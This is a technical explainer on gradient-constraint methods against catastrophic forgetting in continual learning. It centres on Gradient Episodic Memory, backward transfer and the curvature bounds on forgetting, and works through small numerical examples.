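# Gradient constraints against forgetting in sequential learning, and the cost of requiring improvement on old tasks

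## Sequential training, forgetting and backward transfer

Sequential learning, also called continual learning, is the training of one model on a series of tasks with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. Training a neural network on a new task often destroys much of what it learned on older ones, and researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Gradient constraints are one family of remedies. Before each training step, an algorithm checks the proposed parameter change against a condition on the old tasks and alters the change if it violates that condition. Requiring that no old task get worse is a much weaker condition than requiring that every old task improve, so it restricts training less.

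McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. In their best-known experiment, as French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a small network learned the 17 single-digit addition facts involving the number one, and then the 17 involving the number two. Within one to five trials on the new facts, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. They fell to 1% after five more trials, and to zero by 15 trials. French attributes the forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also lets such networks generalize. A network that answers incorrectly may still retain some of the knowledge. Later researchers found that a network could often relearn the lost facts very quickly, although in some cases more of the knowledge had been lost.

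Modern language models are many orders of magnitude larger and can still forget in this way. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, trained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three skills in turn: chemistry questions, the use of software tools and medical reasoning. Under ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, performance on each skill dropped once training moved to the next. Their method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the example answer, largely avoided the drop. By contrast, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in large pretrained models that control robots from images and instructions, even when they are tuned with reinforcement learning on one task after another with no special protection. How much a model forgets therefore depends a good deal on the model and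 on how it is trained.

### What one training step does

Here, a task is a set of examples, each with an input and a desired output, together with a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The model's behavior depends on its parameters θ, a list of adjustable numbers. The gradient of a loss is a list of the same length that gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training repeatedly replaces θ with θ − ηd, where η is a small step size and d is the update direction. In plain gradient descent, d is the gradient of the new task's loss, so the old tasks have no influence on it.

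A model with two parameters can illustrate the consequence. It predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂), and its loss is half the squared error. In the old task, the target output for the input (1, 1) is 2. In the new task, the target for (1, 0) is 0. If the current parameters are (1, 0.8), the old prediction is 1.8, with a loss of 0.02, and the new prediction is 1, with a loss of 0.5. The new task's gradient is (1, 0), so a step with η = 0.1 moves the parameters to (0.9, 0.8). The new loss falls to 0.405, but the old prediction falls to 1.7 and the old loss more than doubles, to 0.045, because both predictions depend on θ₁ and the two tasks' gradients have opposite signs for it.

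There is a simple way to estimate this damage before taking the step. Write g_k for the gradient of the loss L_k on old task k at the current parameters. Then

L_k(θ − ηd) − L_k(θ) ≈ −η⟨g_k, d⟩,

where ⟨g_k, d⟩ is the inner product, obtained by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, give the same expression, with an error that shrinks as the square of the step size, which is why it is called a first-order approximation. If the inner product is positive, a small enough step lowers the old loss; if it is negative, the step raises it. In the example, g₁ is (−0.2, −0.2) and the inner product with (1, 0) is −0.2, so the approximation predicts a rise of 0.02. The true rise is 0.025.

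*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) applies the test to pairs of training examples. It defines transfer as a positive inner product between the two gradients and interference as a negative one. The relation is symmetric, so if learning example A harms example B, learning B also harms A. The inner product is a sum over parameters, and many of its terms can have the opposite sign to the total. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared old-task and new-task gradients in language models one parameter at a time, and found that 50% to 75% of parameters moved the sum toward forgetting, while the rest moved it the other way.

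All of this concerns a single small step. The approximation is much less reliable over a whole fine-tuning run. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) found that first-order models with excellent local accuracy failed to predict which facts a language model would forget.

### Measuring what happens to old tasks

The standard bookkeeping comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After the model finishes each task, they test it on all T tasks and record the results in a matrix R, in which R_{i,j} is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row. Backward transfer is the change in performance on an old task caused by later training, and its average over the old tasks is

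BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (R_{T,i} − R_{i,i}), with i running from 1 to T − 1.

Each term is the final accuracy on an old task minus the accuracy measured just after the model learned that task. A positive value means later training improved accuracy on the old task, and a large negative value is called catastrophic forgetting.

Consider an invented sequence of three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
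|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Task 1 gains 0.10 after the model first learns it, and task 2 loses 0.10. BWT is therefore (0.10 − 0.10)/2 = 0, and average accuracy is 0.843. A second model whose accuracy on old tasks never changed, with a last row of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.88, would have the same BWT and average accuracy. Singh and colleagues also use a measure of forgetting that subtracts the final accuracy on a task from the best accuracy the model ever reached on it. This measure can never be negative, so a gain on one task cannot cancel a loss on another. It is 0.05 for the model in the table and zero for the second model. However, it does not measure improvement beyond the earlier peak.

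This kind of cancellation also occurs in real experiments. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained the language model BERT on a sequence of language-understanding tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters produced average forgetting of 19.9%. With LoRA, which trains small low-rank matrices added to a frozen model, the average was only 0.6%, but that figure combined a loss of 3.3 points on the textual-inference task RTE with a slight gain on the grammar task CoLA. Final average accuracy was lower with LoRA (59.5%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (64.5%). Low forgetting therefore doesn't show that a model is good, because a model that learns less also has less to forget.

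The same problem appears inside a single benchmark. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that recalling one fact does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore count the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. They also correct for guessing, because two models that answer yes-or-no questions at random will show 25% "forgetting" between them. Across almost 30 combinations of commonly used models and training methods, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than the continual-learning literature had led them to expect.

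The full matrix shows changes in accuracy that any summary leaves out. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network with no protection against forgetting on 20 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with its own fixed shuffling of the pixels. Accuracy on the second version fell from 79% just after training on it to 29% after training on the nineteenth. The decline was not steady. Accuracy on the first version fell from 78% to 52% over the next three tasks, and then training on the fifth raised it to 63%, although the procedure was not designed to recover lost accuracy.

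Researchers usually judge how much sequential training hurts performance by comparing it with joint training, in which the model trains on all tasks' data at once. On a variant with rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's network reached an average accuracy of 0.83 when trained on the tasks mixed together and 0.53 when trained on them in sequence, with one pass through the data in both cases. Five passes raised the joint accuracy to 0.89 but made forgetting worse in sequential training, where BWT fell from −0.08 to −0.40 and accuracy fell to 0.43.

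### Replay, penalties and constraints

Joint training needs all the old data. Replay approximates it by training the model on some old examples together with the new ones. The old examples often come from an episodic memory, a small store of examples kept from each old task, but a language model can also generate them itself. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with two million parameters on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Without replay, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. When they sampled examples of the earlier tasks from a frozen copy of the model before each new task and mixed them into the training data, the forgetting disappeared.

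Replay did not let models that were already near capacity learn a new language while keeping the old one, and this limit is likely to apply to any method that keeps the size of the model fixed. Marek and colleagues also took very small models that had absorbed about as much text as they could hold, mainly English, and tuned them on Spanish. The models learned Spanish but lost English when protection was weak, and kept their English but failed to reach the Spanish target when it was strong.

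A different approach penalizes changes to weights that mattered to old tasks by adding a term to the new task's loss. Gradient constraints leave the loss unchanged and restrict the direction of the step, commonly using an episodic memory to estimate each g_k. Papers draw the boundaries between these families differently. *LibContinual* (2025) puts methods that treat continual learning as constrained optimization in their own category, whereas *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2023) groups some of them with methods that reserve part of the network for each task.

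### Do not worsen, leave alone, improve

The first-order approximation turns a wish about old tasks into a condition on d. Three such conditions recur in the literature, and each applies to every old task separately, so that a gain on one cannot pay for a loss on another:

- Do not worsen: ⟨g_k, d⟩ ≥ 0.
- Leave alone: ⟨g_k, d⟩ = 0.
- Improve: ⟨g_k, d⟩ ≥ m, for some margin m greater than zero.

A natural way to impose any of them is to choose the direction closest to the new task's gradient that satisfies the condition. Gradient Episodic Memory, the method that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced along with their metrics, does this for "do not worsen". In the two-parameter example, where the old loss starts at 0.02 and the new loss at 0.5, one step with η = 0.1 gives the following:

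| Condition | Direction d | Old loss after the step | New loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0.0450 | 0.4050 |
| Do not worsen, or leave alone | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.0200 | 0.4513 |
| Improve, with m = 0.04 | (0.4, −0.6) | 0.0162 | 0.4608 |

Protecting the old task removes about half of the progress on the new one, and improving the old task removes a little more. The two weaker conditions give the same direction here only because the tasks conflict. If the new task's target output were 2 instead, its gradient would be (−1, 0) and the inner product would be +0.2. "Do not worsen" would then leave the gradient unchanged, and the step would cut the old loss to 0.005. "Leave alone" is an equality constraint, which rules out improvement as well as harm, so it would change the direction to (−0.5, 0.5), keeping the old loss at 0.02 and slowing progress on the new task.

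A more basic difference is that "improve" can be impossible to satisfy. A step of zero always satisfies "do not worsen" and "leave alone", however many old tasks there are, so an algorithm that finds nothing better can leave the parameters unchanged. A step of zero is not enough for "improve". Suppose the example has a second old task with a target of 1.6 on the input (1, 1), where the first task's target is 2. Its gradient is (0.2, 0.2), exactly opposite to g₁, so any step that lowers one old loss to first order must raise the other. The direction (0.5, −0.5) still improves the new task while leaving both old losses unchanged.

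## Gradient Episodic Memory: one constraint for each old task

Gradient Episodic Memory, or GEM, applies the "do not worsen" condition to each old task separately. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato designed it for a learner that meets many tasks, has few examples of each and sees each example only once. The episodic memory holds M examples in total. If the number of tasks T is known, each task gets M/T places. If T is unknown, the learner can shrink each task's share as new tasks arrive. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato stored the last examples of each task and left cleverer ways of choosing examples to later work.

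### From old losses to inner products

Let L_k be the average loss on the stored examples of task k. While training on task t, GEM aims to reduce the loss on the new examples subject to

L_k(θ) ≤ L_k(θ_{t−1}) for every k < t,

where θ_{t−1} stands for the parameters at the end of training on the previous task. A simpler approach would add the stored losses to the new loss and minimize the sum. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected this to overfit the stored examples, which later researchers disputed. They also decided against distillation, which trains a model to reproduce its own earlier predictions, because holding the predictions fixed leaves an old task no room to improve.

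Gradient Episodic Memory replaces the inequality on losses, which covers the whole of training, with a condition on each step. If no step raises L_k, then L_k cannot end above its starting value, so the learner does not need to keep a copy of the old model for comparison. To first order, the condition is ⟨g_k, d⟩ ≥ 0, with g_k computed on the stored examples.

The stepwise condition is not equivalent to the original. Suppose an old task's loss is 0.30 when training on the new task begins, then falls to 0.20. The original condition would let the loss return to 0.30 if that helped the new task, whereas the stepwise condition is stricter and is meant to prevent any rise. It is also less reliable, because a step of finite size can raise the loss slightly even when the inner product is zero. GEM keeps no record of earlier losses, so it cannot detect whether many small rises add up. The argument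 also assumes that the stored examples represent the old task well.

### The projection and its dual

If the new task's gradient g satisfies every constraint, GEM uses it unchanged. Otherwise it looks for the closest direction that does satisfy them:

minimize ½‖d − g‖² subject to ⟨g_k, d⟩ ≥ 0 for every k < t.

This is a quadratic program, meaning that its objective is quadratic and its constraints are linear. Solving it directly would be awkward because d has one entry per network parameter, and the larger network in the 2017 experiments had 1,109,240 parameters. Every such program has a dual, a second problem with one variable per constraint, whose solution yields the solution of the first. GEM's dual has one variable per old task, or 19 when the learner reaches its twentieth task.

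To derive the dual, let G be the matrix whose rows are the old-task gradients g_1, …, g_{t−1}, so that the constraints read Gd ≥ 0. Give each constraint a multiplier v_k ≥ 0 and form the Lagrangian

½‖d − g‖² − vᵀGd.

For fixed v, this is smallest where its derivative with respect to d is zero, which gives

d = g + Gᵀv = g + Σ v_k g_k.

Substituting this expression back and reversing the sign leaves the dual problem:

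minimize ½vᵀGGᵀv + vᵀGg subject to v ≥ 0.

The size of the solver's problem no longer depends on the size of the network, because its only inputs from the network are the inner products between pairs of old-task gradients, which make up GGᵀ, and the inner products of the old-task gradients with the new one, which make up Gg.

At the optimum, v_k⟨g_k, d⟩ = 0 for every old task, so any task with a positive multiplier has an inner product of exactly zero with d. GEM therefore corrects the direction only enough to remove first-order harm to old tasks. An old task can still improve, but only if its inner product with d happens to be positive. The optimum also satisfies ⟨g, d⟩ = ‖d‖², so a small enough step lowers the new task's loss unless d is zero, in which case no direction improves the new task without harming an old one.

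Take a model with three parameters and two old tasks. The new gradient is g = (−1, 2, 1), and the old gradients are g_1 = (1, 0, 0) and g_2 = (0, 1, 0). The inner products of g with the old gradients are −1 and 2, so a plain step would harm task 1 and help task 2. The dual objective is

½v_1² + ½v_2² − v_1 + 2v_2,

which is smallest, among values of zero or more, at v = (1, 0). GEM therefore adds one copy of g_1 and returns d = (0, 2, 1). Task 1's inner product rises to zero, and task 2 keeps its full gain. The third entry, which affects neither old task to first order, does not change. The price to the new task is small: its rate of improvement, ⟨g, d⟩, falls from 6 to 5.

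The old gradients are perpendicular, so the algorithm could have repaired each conflict separately. This fails when repairing the conflict with one task harms another. If g_2 is instead (−3, −1, 0), the plain gradient has an inner product of 1 with it and satisfies task 2's constraint. But repairing the conflict with task 1 changes the direction to (0, 2, 1), whose inner product with g_2 is −2. Solving for both constraints together gives v = (7, 2) and d = (0, 0, 1), with both inner products at zero. The new task now improves at a rate of 1 instead of 6, so disagreement between old tasks can greatly slow the new task's improvement even when only one of them initially conflicts with the new gradient.

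The original derivation contains a sign error. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined G as −(g_1, …, g_{t−1}) but still required Gd ≥ 0. Taken literally, this would allow only directions whose inner products with the old gradients are zero or negative. On the first version of the example, it gives (−1, 0, 1), which harms task 1 and cancels the improvement on task 2. In *A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory*, Zhou and Li (2021) kept the minus sign in G and reversed the inequality, along with the signs in the dual that depend on it. Their version is equivalent to the one above. The error affects the printed algebra but not the idea, since the constraint that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato first state in terms of inner products has the right sign.

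### Memory strength

The formula d = g + Σ v_k g_k has the same form as a replay step. Training on the new loss plus w_k times each stored loss would use the direction g + Σ w_k g_k. Replay fixes the weights in advance, whereas GEM recomputes them at every step and often sets some to zero. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory*, accordingly class GEM as a hybrid of replay and regularization.

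In practice GEM comes closer to replay than the derivation suggests. After solving the dual, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato added a small constant γ to every multiplier, because they found that this favored improvement on old tasks. The direction becomes

d = g + Σ v_k g_k + γ Σ g_k,

and the last term is exactly what replay with weight γ on each stored loss would contribute. With γ = 0.5, the multipliers in the original example change from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), and the direction changes from (0, 2, 1) to (0.5, 2.5, 1). Both old losses now fall to first order. Their grid search over values from 0 to 1 selected γ = 0.5 on all three benchmarks, so the published GEM results all include this term. They gave no figures for its effect.

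Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction*, studied this setting, which they call memory strength. They report that it raised final average accuracy by 1.85 percentage points on permuted digits and 1.55 on rotated digits. They also describe the actual implementation differently: it solves the dual with the requirement v_k ≥ q in place of v_k ≥ 0, so that q acts as a floor on the multipliers. The two rules give different directions in the example:

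| Rule | Weights on g_1 and g_2 | Direction d | ⟨g_1, d⟩ | ⟨g_2, d⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0, 0 | (−1, 2, 1) | −1 | 2 |
| Replay with weight 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | (−0.5, 2.5, 1) | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| GEM without memory strength | 1, 0 | (0, 2, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| GEM, adding γ = 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | (0.5, 2.5, 1) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| GEM, with a floor of 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | (0, 2.5, 1) | 0 | 2.5 |

The floor does nothing for task 1, whose multiplier already exceeds it, and further helps task 2, which was already improving. Adding γ to the multipliers helps both tasks here, but it can break the constraints that GEM has enforced. In the version of the example where g_2 is (−3, −1, 0), adding 0.5 to both multipliers turns (0, 0, 1) into (−1, −0.5, 1), and task 1's inner product falls back to −1, its value without any protection. A floor cannot break the constraints, because a task's inner product is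 zero when its multiplier ends up above the floor, and zero or positive when the multiplier ends up at the floor.

Neither rule requires old tasks to improve. AImageLab's *GEM*, the documentation page for one research implementation, lists γ as a "margin parameter" with a default of 0.5, which suggests a minimum value for each inner product. Liu and colleagues also treat the floor as equivalent to requiring each inner product to exceed some positive threshold. In the example, however, the floor leaves task 1's inner product at exactly zero. A real margin can also be impossible to satisfy, whereas the optimization problem with a floor always has a solution. Memory strength gives old tasks more weight but doesn't guarantee that any of them will improve. AImageLab's code replaces the gradient, and so applies the extra weight, only when the gradient violates a constraint.

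Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to the small size of the memory. GEM controls the inner product with ĝ_k, the gradient on the stored examples, while forgetting depends on g_k, the gradient on the whole old task. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

⟨g_k, d⟩ ≥ ⟨ĝ_k, d⟩ − Δ,

where Δ is the sum of two terms. One measures how rich the set of permitted directions is, and the other shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a memory of n examples. If the inner product on the memory is merely zero, the true one may be as low as −Δ. Raising the first leaves some room for error. This is a worst-case bound, and it does not separate the effect of that extra room from the plainer possibility that more replay of old examples helps. It does explain why satisfying GEM's constraints perfectly is no guarantee against forgetting, even with very small steps.

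For the same reason, they tried more constraints per task. One variant splits each task's memory in two and imposes a constraint for each half. Another splits the network by layer and requires a nonnegative inner product within every layer. Using both on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 75.5%, while the accuracy on each task just after learning it hardly changed (75.0% and 75.2%). Splitting the memory into three parts instead of two gave worse results, probably because the extra constraints left too few directions to choose from.

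### The 2017 experiments

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on three sequences of 20 tasks. Two used MNIST digits, one with permuted (shuffled) pixels and the other with images rotated by between 0 and 180 degrees. Each task in these two sequences had 1,000 training examples. The third sequence divided CIFAR-100 photographs into groups of five classes, with 2,500 examples per task. The digit networks had two hidden layers of 100 units. For the photographs they used a smaller version of ResNet18, a common image network, with a separate output layer for each task. The learner saw each new example once, in batches of ten.

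Their baselines included a single network with no protection, a set of 20 much smaller networks with one for each task, and, for the digits, a network with a separate input layer for each task. They also ran elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a penalty method. On CIFAR-100 they added iCaRL, which stores old examples, uses them to preserve earlier predictions and classifies a new image by its nearest stored exemplars. The table gives final average accuracy, followed by BWT, for the runs whose full accuracy matrices they published:

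| Method | Permuted digits | Rotated digits | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, no protection | 0.602, −0.198 | 0.531, −0.090 | 0.463, −0.123 |
| One small network per task | 0.452, 0 | 0.624, 0 | 0.424, 0 |
| Separate input layers | 0.756, −0.028 | 0.759, −0.024 | not applicable |
| EWC | 0.619, −0.165 | 0.546, −0.205 | 0.498, −0.080 |
| iCaRL | not applicable | not applicable | 0.546, −0.083 |
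| GEM | 0.826, +0.025 | 0.861, +0.005 | 0.678, +0.004 |

GEM had the highest accuracy on every benchmark and was the only method with positive average backward transfer. The separate small networks had poor accuracy. Training one does not change the others, which prevents forgetting but also prevents any transfer between tasks.

For these results, GEM stored 5,120 examples, or 256 per task. That is just over a quarter of the training data for the digit tasks and about a tenth for CIFAR-100. GEM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose with memory size, from 0.487 with 200 stored examples to 0.579 with 1,280, 0.633 with 2,560 and 0.654 with 5,120. iCaRL gained less over the same range, rising from 0.436 to 0.508. The GEM run in the table above reached 0.678, also with 5,120 examples, so differences of two or three points between single runs deserve little weight.

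On rotated digits, GEM was slightly more accurate than joint training after one pass through the data (0.86 against 0.83). But joint training used each example only once in that pass, while GEM also computed a gradient on the stored examples of every old task at every later step. By the end of the sequence, GEM had used the first task's stored examples in 1,900 gradient calculations. When both methods made five passes, they both reached an accuracy of 0.89.

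### Do gains on old tasks shrink with more training?

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also varied the number of epochs, or passes through each task's data before moving to the next, on rotated digits. They report the following for GEM:

| Epochs per task | Average accuracy | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.88 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 |

The figures suggest that later training improves old tasks mainly when the model has not finished learning them. Subtracting BWT from average accuracy gives a rough value for accuracy just after training on each task: 0.81, 0.86 and 0.91. A task at 0.81 has more room to improve through training on related tasks than one at 0.91, which also has more accuracy to lose. If so, positive backward transfer in this experiment was largely delayed learning, and it would be little evidence of whether a model can keep improving on tasks it already does well.

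The first number is doubtful, however. GEM's full accuracy matrix on this benchmark, after one epoch per task and with the same average accuracy of 0.86, gives a BWT of +0.0048, about a tenth of the +0.05 in the comparison by epochs. The larger figure may be a misprint or come from another run. With the smaller figure, BWT would no longer fall steadily. It would rise from +0.005 at one epoch to +0.02 at two, then drop to a small loss (−0.02) at five.

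The results for individual tasks offer some further support. In the same matrix, accuracy rose on 9 of the 19 old tasks and fell on 10. It rose on all six tasks where the network had scored lowest just after learning them, and fell on all six where it had scored highest. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 45% to 63% on the second task and from 49% to 66% on the third, but fell from 73% to 67% on the seventh.

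But some of this pattern would appear even without any real transfer, because accuracy on rotated digits fluctuated from one task to the next. Accuracy on the tenth task was 87% just after the network learned it, 82% after the eleventh task and 91% after the twelfth. Accuracy on the eleventh task rose from 80% when training on it ended to 90% one task later. A task will seem to improve if its first score happens to fall at a low point, or to decline if it falls at a high one. Backward transfer compares two such scores, so it includes this noise along with any lasting change.

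Liu and colleagues' later runs of GEM, with different settings, support the same conclusion. On permuted digits they trained for 500 batches of ten per task, five times as many as in 2017, with the same 256 stored examples. Accuracy just after learning each task averaged 85%, up from about 80% in the original run, but BWT fell from +2.5 to −4.6 percentage points. BWT was still slightly positive on rotated digits, at +0.6 points, and was −1.4 points on CIFAR-100. More training per task is one plausible reason for the change of sign on permuted digits, but no experiment here varied only the amount of training across all three benchmarks.

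### The cost of one constraint per task

GEM must recompute the gradient on every old task's memory at each step, because the parameters have changed since the previous step. Each gradient takes one backward pass, so each step during task t needs t − 1 passes in addition to the one that ordinary training needs. Over T tasks of equal length, the average is (T − 1)/2 extra passes per step, or 9.5 for 20 tasks. If each extra pass covers a task's whole memory, as the published algorithm specifies, it processes 256 stored examples, compared with ten new examples in the ordinary pass.

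Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured training times on a CPU for the digit benchmarks. The unprotected network took 11 seconds on each. GEM took 77 seconds on permuted digits and 135 on rotated digits, about 7 and 12 times as long. EWC took 179 and 169 seconds, respectively. They identified the old-task gradients as GEM's bottleneck and listed the extra backward passes among its main weaknesses.

The digit networks had fewer than 90,000 parameters, and the results date from early in the field's history. On a model with seven billion parameters, storing 19 old-task gradients at two bytes per number would take 266 gigabytes, before any memory for the model itself. The quadratic program would still have only 19 variables. Most of the compute and memory goes to calculating and storing the rows of G, which is why A-GEM, a later variant, uses a single gradient for all old tasks together. McAlister and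 colleagues judge that this makes the method somewhat less theoretically sound.

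## What a gradient inner product says about the change in an old loss

Gradient Episodic Memory controls the sign of ⟨g_k, d⟩, the slope of an old loss along the step, but forgetting depends on how that loss changes over a step of finite length. The slope and the change can differ in sign because the loss curves, because the learner only estimates g_k, and because many optimizers alter the step after the constraint is applied. A bound on the curvature limits how far the actual change can be from the change predicted by the true slope along the final step.

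### From a slope to a bound

The usual assumption is smoothness. A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance that the parameters move:

‖∇L_k(u) − ∇L_k(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for all u and v.

Now follow the old loss along the straight line from θ to θ − ηd. The total change is the slope added up along the way:

L_k(θ − ηd) − L_k(θ) = −η ∫₀¹ ⟨∇L_k(θ − sηd), d⟩ ds.

The first-order estimate, −η⟨g_k, d⟩, uses the gradient at the start of the line for every point on it. After a fraction s of the step, the parameters have moved a distance of sη‖d‖, so the gradient has changed by at most βsη‖d‖ and its inner product with d by at most βsη‖d‖². Averaging over s from 0 to 1 contributes a factor of one half, and the η in front of the integral contributes another η:

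|L_k(θ − ηd) − L_k(θ) + η⟨g_k, d⟩| ≤ (β/2)η²‖d‖².

Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) derive the inequality this way in *On the Convergence of Continual Learning with Adaptive Methods* and base their analysis of forgetting on it. The true change in the old loss lies within (β/2)η²‖d‖² of the first-order estimate.

In the three-parameter example used for GEM, the new gradient is g = (−1, 2, 1) and the old gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). With β = 1 and η = 0.1, the bound gives these ranges:

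| Direction d | ‖d‖² | Change in task 1's loss | Change in task 2's loss | Cosine between d and g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, (−1, 2, 1) | 6 | +0.07 to +0.13 | −0.23 to −0.17 | 1 |
| GEM, (0, 2, 1) | 5 | −0.025 to +0.025 | −0.225 to −0.175 | 0.91 |
| GEM, adding γ = 0.5, (0.5, 2.5, 1) | 7.5 | −0.0875 to −0.0125 | −0.2875 to −0.2125 | 0.82 |

GEM's direction meets task 1's constraint exactly, yet task 1's loss may rise by up to 0.025. With the extra weight γ, the loss must fall by at least 0.0125. These are the tightest bounds possible from the gradient and smoothness constant alone. If u is the displacement from the current parameters, a loss that changes by u₁ + ½‖u‖² has the same gradient and smoothness constant, and it rises by exactly 0.025 along GEM's direction and falls by exactly 0.0125 when γ is included.

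### The largest safe step

The bound guarantees a decrease in the old loss when the first-order gain exceeds the largest possible curvature cost, that is, when η⟨g_k, d⟩ > (β/2)η²‖d‖². Dividing by η gives the condition

0 < η < 2⟨g_k, d⟩ / (β‖d‖²).

For task 1 and d = (0.5, 2.5, 1), the step-size limit is 2 × 0.5/7.5, or about 0.133. A step of 0.1 is guaranteed to lower the loss, but a step of 0.2 could raise it by up to 0.05. When the inner product is zero, the limit is zero, so no step size guarantees a decrease. The guaranteed decrease is largest at half the limit, where it equals ⟨g_k, d⟩²/(2β‖d‖²).

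The same formula gives the guaranteed decrease in the new loss. If that loss also has β = 1 and each direction uses its own best step size, the guaranteed decrease is 3 for the plain gradient, 2.5 for GEM and about 2.02 with γ = 0.5. Adding γ reduces the decrease even though it raises the slope ⟨g, d⟩ from 5 to 5.5, because it also makes the direction longer, which calls for a smaller step size. The guaranteed decrease is proportional to the squared cosine between d and g, so the cosine is a better measure than the slope of how much progress on the new task is lost.

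More weight on old tasks does not always make a step safer. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove the step-size condition for replay, where the direction is g + λg_k with weight λ, and point out that a larger λ also increases the curvature term. In the example, replaying task 1 with λ = 1.5 guarantees a decrease in its loss for step sizes up to 0.19. The limit rises to about 0.45 at λ = 3.24, then falls back to 0.19 by λ = 11 because the replay term has made the direction so long.

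### Errors that add up over many steps

Adding the upper half of the bound over a run of steps gives

L_k(end) − L_k(start) ≤ −Σ η_t⟨g_{k,t}, d_t⟩ + (β/2) Σ η_t²‖d_t‖²,

where g_{k,t} is the old-task gradient at step t. If every step satisfies GEM's constraint, the sum of inner products cannot be negative, and the old loss rises by at most (β/2)Σ η_t²‖d_t‖². A hundred steps with η = 0.1 and ‖d‖² = 5 could raise it by 2.5. A thousand steps with η = 0.01 can carry the parameters just as far but could raise it by only 0.25. Small steps help, but they need more computation to reach the same place.

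Ma and colleagues construct a case in which the rise is as large as the bound allows. The old loss is ½‖θ‖² with two parameters, so points of equal loss form circles. A step at right angles to the gradient follows the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle. If each step is a tenth as long as the current distance from the center, the loss grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps it is 2.7 times its starting value, even though each step's inner product with the gradient was zero.

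The old loss rises much more when the learner uses an old gradient for several steps before recomputing it. If the learner recomputes the gradient only every ten steps, it follows the same tangent for all ten, and the loss doubles over that interval. After 100 steps the loss has grown by a factor of 1,024. In general, recomputing every r steps multiplies the worst-case rise by r for the same sum of squared step lengths. GEM avoids this by recomputing each old gradient at every step.

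### When the old gradient is zero

Training on a task tends to end near a minimum of its loss, where the gradient is close to zero. At an exact minimum, ⟨g_k, d⟩ is zero for every direction. Every step passes both "do not worsen" and "leave alone", and "improve" with any positive margin has no solution. Extra weight on g_k makes no difference either. For small steps, the damage then comes almost entirely from curvature. It is approximately

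½η² dᵀH_k d,

where H_k is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss.

In the earlier two-parameter model, the old task has a target of 2 on the input (1, 1) and the new task has a target of 0 on (1, 0). When the parameters are (1, 1), the old loss and its gradient are both zero. GEM therefore accepts the new gradient, (1, 0), unchanged, and a step with η = 0.1 raises the old loss to 0.005. The old gradient is now (−0.1, −0.1), so the constraint starts to have an effect. From then on GEM moves along (1, −1), which doesn't change the old prediction, and the old loss stays at 0.005 while the new task is learned completely. The entire increase in the old loss comes from the first step, and it would have been 25 times as large with η = 0.5. The Hessian could have been used to identify the harmless direction from the start, since (1, −1)ᵀH_k(1, −1) is zero.

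This is the basis of the quadratic account of forgetting. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) approximates forgetting by expanding the old loss around the old solution. If Δ is the total parameter change during the new task and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the old Hessian (the curvature in the sharpest direction), then forgetting is at most about ½λ_max‖Δ‖². Forgetting should therefore be lower when the old minimum is flat or when the new task moves the parameters less. If Δ is equally likely to point in any direction, average curvature predicts forgetting better than the maximum. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), which studies whether new-task updates align with directions in which the old loss curves sharply, also attributes all forgetting that starts from an exact minimum to second-order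 and higher terms.

Lanzillotta and colleagues turn the quadratic account into a theorem about many tasks. They assume that training on each task ends near a minimum, with a gradient close to zero and no direction of negative curvature, and that the solutions to all the tasks lie close together. If there has been no average forgetting so far, learning task t then produces average forgetting of

½ Δᵀ [(1/t) Σ H_k] Δ,

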